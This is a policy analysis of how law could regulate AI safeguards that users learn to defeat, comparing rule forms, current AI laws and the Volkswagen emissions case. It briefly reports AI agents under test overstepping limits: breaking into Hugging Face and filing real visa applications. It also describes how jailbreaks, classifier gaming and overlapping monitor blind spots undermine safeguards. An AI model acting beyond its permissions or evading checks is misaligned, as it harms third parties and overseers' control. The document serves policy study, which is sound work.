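# Writing compliance standards for AI safeguards that users keep learning to defeat

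## AI safeguards, the people who defeat them, and the forms a rule can take

An AI safeguard is a measure that stops an AI system from giving harmful help, such as working code for a cyberattack. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, train safeguards into the model and build more around it. Some users look for ways to get past them. When one succeeds, the company fixes the fault and the users start again. It is hard to write a legal standard for safeguards because these users defeat them on purpose and learn from every fix, whereas most product-safety law deals with wear, accidents and carelessness.

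Lawmakers have already dealt with people who defeat safeguards in vehicle emissions, computer security and online content, and they have used quite different kinds of rule. Some rules name the equipment a firm must fit, while others set a result, demand a plan or impose a broad duty of care. Governments now face this choice for AI. In June 2026 the US government used export controls against Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, over a reported bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

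### The layers around a hosted model

A hosted model runs on a company's servers, so the company can place several safeguards between a request and an answer. (With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, users can remove most of them on their own machines.) The innermost safeguard is trained refusal. During training, human or AI raters score the model's answers, and the model learns to decline harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, treats this as the first line of defence but too weak to prevent all misuse.

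The model has filters around it, usually smaller AI systems called classifiers. An input filter reads the request, an output filter reads the answer, and either can stop the exchange. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, such filters are now standard on frontier models, the most capable of their day, although those that read text can add considerable delay and computation. When a classifier on Fable 5 blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to an older model. Anthropic deliberately sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It calls this extra range of blocked requests a "safety margin".

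Account monitoring works more slowly. The company searches stored conversations for patterns of misuse and can then restrict or close an account. This requires keeping records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the company began requiring 30-day retention of customer data for that model, which hurt its relations with customers.

Identity and age checks determine who may use a system or its more dangerous functions. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI similarly announced that a group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions first. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on its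 own scale. Such checks can be weak in practice. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time.

Different companies may run different layers of the same product. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on models in use, records that OpenAI supplies developers with a kit for filtering inputs, outputs and calls to outside tools, but that the developers write the actual rules. OpenAI's guidance on know-your-customer checks is advisory, and OpenAI leaves the checks entirely to the developer. Google's cloud service puts its own filter for child sexual abuse images in front of the Anthropic models it hosts. A statute that binds "the provider" has to specify which of these firms that is.

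Anthropic calls the combination of layers "defense in depth". How much protection the extra layers add depends on whether they miss the same requests. If two filters each miss one harmful request in ten, and their misses are unrelated, the pair misses one in a hundred. If both miss the same requests, the second filter adds nothing. The finding stated in the title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) points towards the second case, which is a reason for drafters not to give credit for the number of layers alone.

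### What counts as a bypass

A bypass is a way of using an AI system that gets past its safeguards. It is called a jailbreak when the user does it by prompting. For example, a school might set a homework tutor to give hints but never the answers. A pupil tells the tutor that she has already handed in her work and only wants to check it, and the tutor gives her the answer. If the school then instructs the tutor to disregard that story, the next pupil will try a different one.

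Anthropic sorts bypasses by how much they unlock. Minor ones reach only into the safety margin, narrow harmful ones unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks unlock an entire class of such behaviours. Other testers define "universal" differently, so a legal text that uses the word has to define it. Before Fable 5's release, government, private and in-house testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Even so, Anthropic suspects that no developer can at present achieve perfect resistance, and expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. As a developer, Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, a rule that forbids every bypass would effectively ban the product.

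### Three adversaries

Adversarial users try to defeat a safeguard and adapt when it changes. They are numerous, often anonymous and frequently abroad, which limits what account terms and criminal law can do about them. Their requests do not always reveal their motives. In its published list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, Anthropic puts penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's own systems) and writing exploits under "high-risk dual use", because security professionals and criminals ask for the same things. Telling them apart requires knowing who is doing the work and with whose permission.

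Users do not need to invent a bypass if a supplier sells or shares one. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks has a separate axis for this, called "discoverability". A technique that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publication alone can therefore raise a bypass from zero to the full score on that axis, even if the model and its users' skill stay the same. Suppliers are fewer than users and easier to find, but security researchers also share bypasses to get them fixed, and Anthropic invites such reports through the disclosure platform HackerOne.

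A regulated firm can defend the safeguard and still undermine the rule by building to pass the test. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, whose criticism of performance standards draws on the car industry, lists a "teaching to the test" effect among their drawbacks in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2019), a talk to US pipeline regulators. An AI developer that knows the test prompts can train its classifier on them, score almost perfectly and remain vulnerable to the same requests in different words. Detailed rules invite similar conduct. Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a review for the British government, cites studies that attribute the collapses of Enron and WorldCom to accountants' creative compliance with prescriptive standards. This can happen without anyone at the firm being dishonest, because engineers with a deadline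 improve whatever the inspector measures.

A rule that handles one of these adversaries may not affect the others. For example, banning the sale of bypasses does not strengthen a weak filter, and testing the filter honestly does not stop users from trading working prompts on a forum.

### Four forms of rule

Coglianese sorts rules by whether they require a means (an action) or an end (a result), and by whether they target one link in the chain of causes that leads to harm or the harm itself. A National Academies committee on which he sat adopted the scheme in 2018 for hazardous industries. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* calls the narrow target "micro" and the broad one "macro". The clauses below apply each of the four combinations to the same safeguard, which keeps a hosted model from writing ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the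 victim pays). The numbers are placeholders.

| Form | What it commands | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | A narrow means | "The provider shall run a classifier on every request and every answer, and shall withhold any answer that the classifier flags as ransomware." |
| Performance-based | A narrow end | "When ten expert testers each spend 40 hours on the model, adapting their attempts as they go, none shall obtain working ransomware." |
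| Management-based | A broad means | "The provider shall keep a written plan of how its model could contribute to ransomware attacks, test its safeguards against the plan every three months, correct any fault, and keep records for inspection." |
| General duty | A broad end | "The provider shall take reasonable care that its model does not contribute to ransomware attacks." |

An inspector can check the prescriptive clause quickly, but a provider with a poor classifier complies with it, even after users have learned to get around the classifier. The National Academies note that such a rule also leaves industry little room to switch to a better method without a waiver or repeal.

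The performance-based clause targets the harm more directly and lets the firm choose its method, so its effectiveness depends on the test. Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, distinguish standards that rely on measurement, such as a monitor in a smokestack, from standards that rely on prediction, such as a computer simulation of a nuclear plant. The ransomware test resembles a measurement but is really a prediction, because it uses ten hired testers to estimate what all later attackers will be able to do. Coglianese and Nash also contrast a rule that vegetation beside a railway must not become "a fire hazard" with a more precise one that keeps it three feet from the track. "Working ransomware" is closer to the less precise wording, so a drafter would have to define it. If only one kind of classifier can pass the test, Coglianese's analysis implies that the clause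 is no more flexible than one that prescribes that classifier.

Management-based rules act at the planning stage. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that they work best where firms differ and a regulator would struggle to monitor results. In their leading example, food safety, a processor must identify each point in production where it can control contamination, set a limit for that point and monitor it. When a reading breaks the limit, the firm must find the cause, prevent a recurrence and keep the affected food off the market. An AI developer could treat a newly found bypass of a safeguard in much the same way.

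Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, prefer this form to the others for AI in general. They argue that AI systems are too varied, and change too fast, for fixed design rules or uniform performance tests, and that the law should instead require firms themselves to monitor the risks. They allow exceptions, such as putting an AI-assisted car brake through the ordinary brake test, or requiring a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm. Their point about variety applies less to ransomware, which is one fairly well-specified harm, but their point about change still holds because the attackers keep changing. They also cite evidence that planning rules reduced toxic air pollution and food-borne illness, which is encouraging, although customers in those fields were not trying to defeat the plans. There is a standing risk that firms will treat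 planning as paperwork, since a regulator without technical staff cannot tell a serious plan from one written for show.

The general duty covers bypasses that no drafter foresaw, which none of the other clauses is certain to do. However, its penalties come after the harm, and according to the National Academies, firms may discount them because managers expect no incident or count on bankruptcy and insurance to limit the loss. "Reasonable care" also doesn't fit neatly into a scheme of means and ends, because a court that applies it looks at the firm's conduct as well as the result. A pure ends rule would make the provider pay for the harm however careful it had been.

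In practice, regulators mix these forms. Decker found pure versions rare, and Coglianese presented case studies on pipelines and offshore oil in which regulators used all four. Some officials say "performance-based" when they mean a duty to plan, so the verb in a clause is a better guide to its form than the label. The advantages and drawbacks above are sensible expectations, but Coglianese reported a "paucity of systematic empirical evidence" for them.

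### Fixed rules and ratcheting rules

Whatever their form, rules also differ in whether they tighten over time. A ratcheting rule raises the required level by a stated procedure as attacks or defences advance, and any of the four sample clauses could do this. The regulator could add measures to the prescriptive list each year. It could raise the testers' 40 hours to 80, or make the test harder within the same 40 hours by letting testers use every bypass published since the last test. The management-based clause could require the provider to add each newly reported bypass to its plan within 14 days. The general duty tightens without amendment, because what counts as reasonable care changes with what careful firms do, though firms may not learn the new level until a court decides a case. A fixed rule that names a filter or a static set of test prompts gives less protection as users get better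 at defeating safeguards.

Few rules are updated on a schedule. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, examined 32 US initiatives for revising existing rules. Only five combined a prior commitment to review with an organised effort to gather new evidence. Six others included a promise of regular review, but the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept it. Their best example is the national air quality standards, which the law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review every five years. The agency has often run late, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits and court orders. Still, the reviews changed many standards, and for airborne particles they changed what was measured. Regulators first measured total suspended particles, then those under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5, as studies linked the smaller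 particles to disease. A safeguard rule may need the same freedom to change what it measures, for example from the share of attempts to defeat the safeguard that succeed to the expert time a successful attempt takes.

Some of the air standards became looser on review, which a strict ratchet would not allow. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) likewise proposes AI thresholds, modeled on bank capital rules, that would tighten when capabilities surge and relax in calmer periods. It adds that developers trying to evade the rules would find it harder to time their releases around a moving threshold. A moving threshold also makes it harder for an honest developer to know what it must build.

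### Five questions for any precedent

The rules that other fields have tried differ in form, target and age, but we can compare them with one another and with a rule for AI safeguards by asking five questions.

1. Whom does the rule bind? It may be the developer, the company that hosts the model, the business that builds an application on it, the user, or the supplier of bypasses. A duty works only on someone the regulator can find and who is able to do what it requires.

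2. How do new bypasses come to notice? The firm's own monitoring, outside researchers and official tests can all reveal them before anyone suffers harm. Where the law gives firms a reason not to look, or researchers a reason not to report, the news arrives with the victims.

3. How fast does the rule respond? Five years is the nominal cycle for air quality. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier against a reported bypass in under three weeks. Legislation will never keep that pace, so the text needs some way to require a repair without an amendment.

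4. What do legitimate users pay? They pay in false refusals, in delay, and in privacy when a firm stores conversations or checks identities. The amounts can be large. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, and many of the earlier diversions had fallen on everyday questions about health and education.

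5. Can anyone prove a breach? A missing classifier is easy to prove. Lack of reasonable care takes expert evidence about what comparable firms were doing, and a failed test can be hard to repeat when both the model and the testers vary. Much therefore depends on who carries the burden of proof and on what records survive. *Beyond Training* notes of one provider that its classifier weights and thresholds are proprietary, and if a firm keeps conversations for only 30 days, an investigator who arrives in the third month may find nothing left to examine.

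## What AI laws and codes now require of safeguards

By December 2026 the EU, California and New York had enacted laws on the most capable AI models, and six American companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Most of these rules are management-based, meaning they require developers to plan, test, document their work and correct problems. A few mention attacks on safeguards. None of the rules specifies how hard a safeguard must be to defeat, whether measured by attack success rate, hours of expert time or anything else.

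| Rule | Legal standing in December 2026 | Maximum penalty | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Enacted; applies to listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is higher | General duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding since 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 | The same | Management-based, with some general duties |
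| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary; signatories use it to show compliance with Article 55 | None of its own | Management-based, with one loose performance clause |
| California, SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Management-based |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Management-based |
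| White House accord | Voluntary | None | Management-based |
| White House demand for incident reports | Officials call it mandatory | None stated | Reporting duty |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use, for example in recruitment, credit scoring or border control. These systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article lists attacks that providers' technical measures should address "where appropriate", including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It is worded like a performance standard but doesn't say how to measure resilience, so in practice it imposes a general duty until technical standards specify what it requires.

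The article fits AI safeguards badly in two respects. First, a court could go either way on whether a paying customer who talks a chatbot out of a refusal is "unauthorised", because he has permission to use the chatbot, though not for that purpose. A job applicant who tampers with the input to an employer's screening tool, by contrast, is plainly a third party. Second, the article does not cover a general chatbot that might write ransomware, unless someone uses it for one of the high-risk purposes.

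Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. The EU had planned to apply it from August 2026 but postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 15 will now apply to listed high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives that date for another duty in the same postponed chapter, which requires certain organisations that use these systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights. For AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028.

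Article 55 is more relevant to safeguards. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", meaning attacks on its own model, but there is no pass mark. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its hardware. This security duty mostly concerns theft of the model, though one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the threats that the protection should take into account. Courts use recitals to interpret articles, but a recital creates no duty by itself.

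The Code of Practice is more detailed. According to the Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025), its Safety and Security chapter sets out a cycle that a provider goes through before each major release. The provider always considers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It writes scenarios for how each could cause harm, tests the model against them, estimates likelihood and severity, and compares the result with risk tiers it set beforehand. If a risk is too high, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the cycle.

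The Code also addresses bypass more directly than any of the other rules. It requires signatories' safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks (retraining a model to remove its refusals) as examples. This is a loose performance-based rule, and how loose depends on what counts as "sufficiently" robust. The aim is to reduce risk to an acceptable level, but CSET points out that providers decide what is acceptable. They must define that level in advance and in measurable terms, which stops them from relaxing it just before a launch but not from choosing a lenient level to begin with.

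The public will have trouble judging that choice because, according to CSET, signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only under limited conditions. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, receives the full reports. Providers must generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

Signing the code is optional. The Act lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a European standard exists, but it reserves the formal "presumption of conformity" for such standards. CSET says that signatories to the code get this presumption too, meaning that regulators will take adherence as compliance. A company that declines to sign, as Meta said it would, must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

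Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines. The power to evaluate matters most for safeguards, because an official who doubts a provider's test results can have experts attack the model. Uuk reports that by late November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents, including how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. That month three campaign groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to use the full range of powers. They noted that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations and wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

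### California and New York

California's SB 53 goes furthest in letting a developer write its own rule. It applies in full to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover a list of topics, including how the company applies mitigations, how it reviews whether they are adequate before release, and how it uses outsiders to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations". The statute does not prescribe what the company must say about any of them.

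Once published, the framework binds the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the fine of up to $1 million applies to each violation of a developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear". The company can change its framework without the state's consent, but it has to publish a material change within 30 days, with a justification.

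SB 53 is also narrow in scope. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A bypass that lets petty criminals write better ransomware would usually fall outside that definition.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), makes a reasonable case for such a modest law. It argues that lawmakers may entrench bad policy if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 addresses this problem by making companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. It lets companies design their own risk management, since they hold much of the expertise, and gives public bodies some means of verifying their claims. The report regards the law as a first step and recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation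 and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the episode did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. No user had bypassed a safeguard in that case, but the threshold also matters for bypasses. The incidents that must be reported under California's SB 53 mostly involve actual injury, a catastrophic risk that has come about, or a model that deceives its developer. A company therefore does not have to report a universal jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone misuses it.

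The same incident met the European threshold, but Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the threshold may miss future incidents. GovAI adds that EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation even when a company reports an incident.

New York's RAISE Act began as a general duty and was amended into a set of specific procedures. The bill that passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A prosecutor could have argued that a safeguard which any determined user could defeat made the release unreasonable, however good the company's paperwork. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature, which passed them in 2026. The amended law drops the prohibition and largely follows SB 53 in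 requiring developers to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has also adopted a framework similar to California's, according to Singer and colleagues.

### The White House accord and the demand for incident reports

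No single federal law is aimed at developers of highly capable AI (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, September 2026), though general consumer-protection law still applies to them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, did not change this. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later announcements).

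*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. The company runs internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults. An external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls, and a committee of independent board members oversees the other three layers. According to the accord, Congress or regulators might one day turn these measures into law. For now it creates no regulatory requirement, and President Trump called it "morally binding".

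*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies later agreed on, citing a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim for a first compliance review by the board committee. The auditors have no deadline to finish. The deadline for hiring them is also a month before the deadline for the standards they will presumably audit against, and each company writes its own standards. An auditor can therefore confirm that a classifier meets the company's standard, but not whether the standard would stop a determined user.

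The incident-reporting demand came in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department form. The leaders of the White House task force on AI said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, found no enforcement mechanism or penalty in the statement. The task force held its first formal meeting a week later. Members discussed no new laws or rules there, according to a White House account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The demand's legal basis is therefore open to question, but companies that sell to the government or fear its export controls may comply anyway.

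Federal documents differ on whether a jailbreak counts as an incident. The defence official Emil Michael is building the reporting system, and Stan's October article includes jailbreaks among the events it should bring to the government's attention. Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance in the same week. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. Actions directed by an adversary do not count as the primary cause. The distinction is sensible, since a model that misbehaves unprompted needs a different repair from one that a user has tricked. But a safeguard rule that borrowed this definition would exclude the jailbreaks it is meant to cover.

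The guidance's category of near-misses is more useful. It covers events that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A similar category for bypasses would include the researcher's unexploited universal jailbreak, which California's definition leaves out.

This field has few prescriptive rules, and the best-known ones deal with emergency shutdown. TechTarget's *Developers facing a patchwork of competing AI safety regulations* (2026) mentions a Kill Switch Act pending in the US House of Representatives and a Chinese framework that calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control". A shutdown switch could stop misuse of a model only after someone had noticed the misuse, and legitimate users would also lose the service.

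### What developers' frameworks promise

The Code and SB 53 both rely on documents that companies write, so their strength depends on what those documents contain. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from risk management in AI and in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

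According to the study, a framework should show that its safeguards are sufficient. It should state how much risk the company will accept, pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable level of protection, and explain why reaching that level keeps the risk within the limit. For example, if a model can give a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen, the framework might require safeguards that withstand a stated number of hours of expert attack, give reasons for choosing that number, and require a pause in deployment if the safeguards fail.

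The frameworks fell well short of this. Every developer scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Companies tended to promise future safeguards without specifying them. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies may be unable to show that their thresholds and mitigations are properly calibrated. An outside reader would struggle to tell whether a planned safeguard was adequate or whether the company had kept its promise.

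Low scores do not show that the safeguards are weak, because the study assessed documents, and a company can have an excellent classifier but a vague framework. The scoring involved some subjective judgement and gave more credit for the presence of a commitment than for its quality. The study also acknowledges that low scores may be natural in a young field measured against industries with decades of practice. The assessment came just before SB 53 took effect, so companies may since have tightened their wording, or loosened it now that a fine depends on it.

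### Can a duty to plan survive new attacks?

The best argument for management-based rules is that they don't become obsolete when users find a new bypass, as a rule that names a classifier can. The company has to correct the bypass like any other fault, and nobody has to amend the rule. The Code's phrase "adversarial pressure" covers attacks that no one had thought of when the drafters chose it.

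The objection is that the duty may survive but require little. Imagine two developers under SB 53. The first publishes a framework promising that ten outside experts will each attack its safeguards for 40 hours before release, and that it will repair any universal jailbreak within 14 days. The second promises to "apply and review mitigations as appropriate". Users then find the same jailbreak in both products. The first company repairs it on day 20, and the second leaves it open for three months. California's attorney general has a clear case against the first company and a doubtful one against the second, although the second endangered the public far more.

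A law that enforces whatever a company has promised gives the company a reason to promise less. The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found predates SB 53, and fines are unlikely to fix it. Publishing the frameworks puts pressure on companies to promise more, because customers, investors and journalists can compare them, and a company with a conspicuously empty one may suffer for it. That pressure will probably be weakest on companies that sell mainly on price.

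The EU's version works better. The second company could not honestly sign the Code with that sentence, since the Code requires measurable risk tiers fixed in advance and safeguards robust enough to meet them. If it refused to sign, it would have to satisfy the Commission in some other way. The Commission could also have its own experts test the model and find the open jailbreak, regardless of what was in the documents. Such testing depends on the EU having enough skilled testers, a concern raised in the November letter to EU leaders. The Code also leaves the company free to pick an undemanding tier.

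A legislature could keep the flexibility and close much of the loophole by requiring every framework to state, in numbers, how much expert effort its safeguards must withstand and how quickly the company will repair a bypass. Both developers would then have made commitments specific enough to be broken. Some companies would choose easy numbers, so the law would also need a minimum, which would be a performance standard and require a test. Stelling and colleagues give a rough idea of how high a minimum for the frameworks could be without requiring anything untried. A company that adopted the best commitment any competitor had already made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. They also found that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors. A minimum set relative to the industry would fall if the leading companies relaxed their standards together.

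## When the manufacturer cheats the test: emissions standards and Volkswagen

A minimum standard for AI safeguards would need a test, and vehicle emissions law has relied on tests for decades. Volkswagen fraudulently passed those tests for years with diesel cars that exceeded the emissions limit on the road.

An emissions limit is a performance-based rule, meaning that the regulator sets the most pollution a car may emit per kilometre and leaves the engineering to the manufacturer. The Volkswagen case concerned nitrogen oxides (NOx), harmful gases in diesel exhaust. *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016) gives the limits for the cars involved as 43.5 milligrams per kilometre in the United States and 180 in the EU. A technician tests a car on a chassis dynamometer, a kind of treadmill, by running it through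 a set pattern of speeds called a driving cycle. The main American cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 kilometres. If the car stays under the limit, the regulator certifies the model and the manufacturer can sell it.

The driving cycle used in emissions tests is public and always the same, so the test is fair and any laboratory can repeat it. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, points out that this also lets a manufacturer program its cars to behave differently during the test.

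### How the software recognised the test

Volkswagen had an engineering reason to want two modes. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine cuts NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the filter that traps it. According to a New York State complaint that Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted 50,000 miles in normal use, but the rules required 120,000.

The engine software treated each trip as a test at first. It tracked the time since the car had started moving and the distance covered, and compared them with stored curves that closely followed the official driving cycles. Once a trip had strayed outside every curve, the software switched to the dirtier mode. Later versions stored ten sets of curves, and for three of them the software also checked the steering wheel, because a car tested on rollers isn't steered. Mistaking a real journey for a test did not defeat the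 scheme, because the car only ran clean for a while.

The fraud came to light when researchers at West Virginia University measured cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder et al., 2014) reports their tests of three diesels on five routes in California. One emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit, and another 5 to 20 times. The third mostly met the limit, except on a hilly rural route. In the state's laboratory, the first two cars had emitted about half the limit or less. The researchers acknowledged that three cars are a small sample, but ordinary variation could hardly explain a gap that large.

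In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused Volkswagen of breaking the law. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports about 590,000 affected cars in the US, some of which emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen acknowledged that about 11 million vehicles worldwide had similar software. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, on top of civil settlements.

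### The legal definition of a defeat device

Volkswagen's cars had passed the required tests, so prosecutors needed a rule about how the cars behaved outside them. The existing US rule starts by defining an "auxiliary emission control device" as any element of design, including software, that senses something such as temperature or speed in order to change how the emission controls work. These devices are common and mostly legitimate. According to Scientific American, most cars adjust their emissions when climbing a steep hill or pulling a heavy load.

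Such a device becomes a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in situations that a driver can reasonably expect to meet in "normal vehicle operation and use". The current text, in eCFR's *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution*, has four exceptions:

- the official driving cycles already substantially include those conditions;
- the device is needed to protect the vehicle against damage or accident;
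- the device does no more than starting the engine requires;
- the device is fitted only to emergency vehicles, to stop them losing power during a response.

Small differences in wording can change which devices such a definition covers. An older American version, still printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2004), applied only to "normal urban" driving, so it might not have covered a device that worked only on motorways.

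The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Information requirements* (2011) also required a manufacturer applying for a certificate to list every auxiliary device, state what it sensed and controlled, justify it, and explain why it was not a defeat device. Failure to disclose a device was a second violation, and one the EPA could prove more easily. When the agency accused Volkswagen over its larger engines, the company at first denied that the software was a defeat device but admitted that it had not followed the disclosure procedure.

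### How carmakers used the European exception

The EU's definition was almost identical, with the same exceptions apart from the one for emergency vehicles. However, Muncrief and colleagues found that the EU rules did not specify how a manufacturer should disclose a device or apply for an exception, or who should decide. Volkswagen representatives told a British parliamentary committee that EU law did not require manufacturers to "declare software". They also argued that exhaust recirculation, the main NOx control on most of these cars, was not part of the emission control system.

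Other carmakers relied on the exception for engine protection. According to an article from the University of Michigan, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road after the scandal. About 90% exceeded the limit, and average emissions were more than six times the standard. The manufacturers had not hidden their devices, which they claimed were exempt.

Many of these devices were "temperature windows", software that reduced exhaust recirculation in cold or hot weather. Volkswagen included one in the update that replaced its illegal software, and the German authority approved it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this update in July 2022. The Court's summary, *Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system* (2022), describes cars that met the NOx limit only between 15 and 33°C. Because temperatures below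 15°C are normal in Europe, the Court held that the window was in principle a defeat device.

The Court then narrowed the exception. A manufacturer can rely on engine protection only if the device prevents an immediate risk of damage or accident serious enough to endanger people while the car is driven. Preventing clogging and ageing is not enough. There must also have been no other technical solution when the authority approved the car. Even a device that meets these conditions is illegal if it operates for most of the year under normal driving conditions, because the exception would then apply more often than the rule.

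According to Insurance Journal (2022), Volkswagen replied that the temperature window in its models began at 10°C rather than 15°C, and that the ruling confirmed its legal position. The Court went further in *A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability for an unlawful defeat device* (2025), holding that official approval of a car or device does not protect the manufacturer from liability.

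### What regulators changed

Within a week of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers to expect extra tests, which could use any driving cycles and conditions that a car might reasonably meet in normal use (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). It did not tell them which ones it would use. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2011) already gave the agency this power while Volkswagen was selling the cars.

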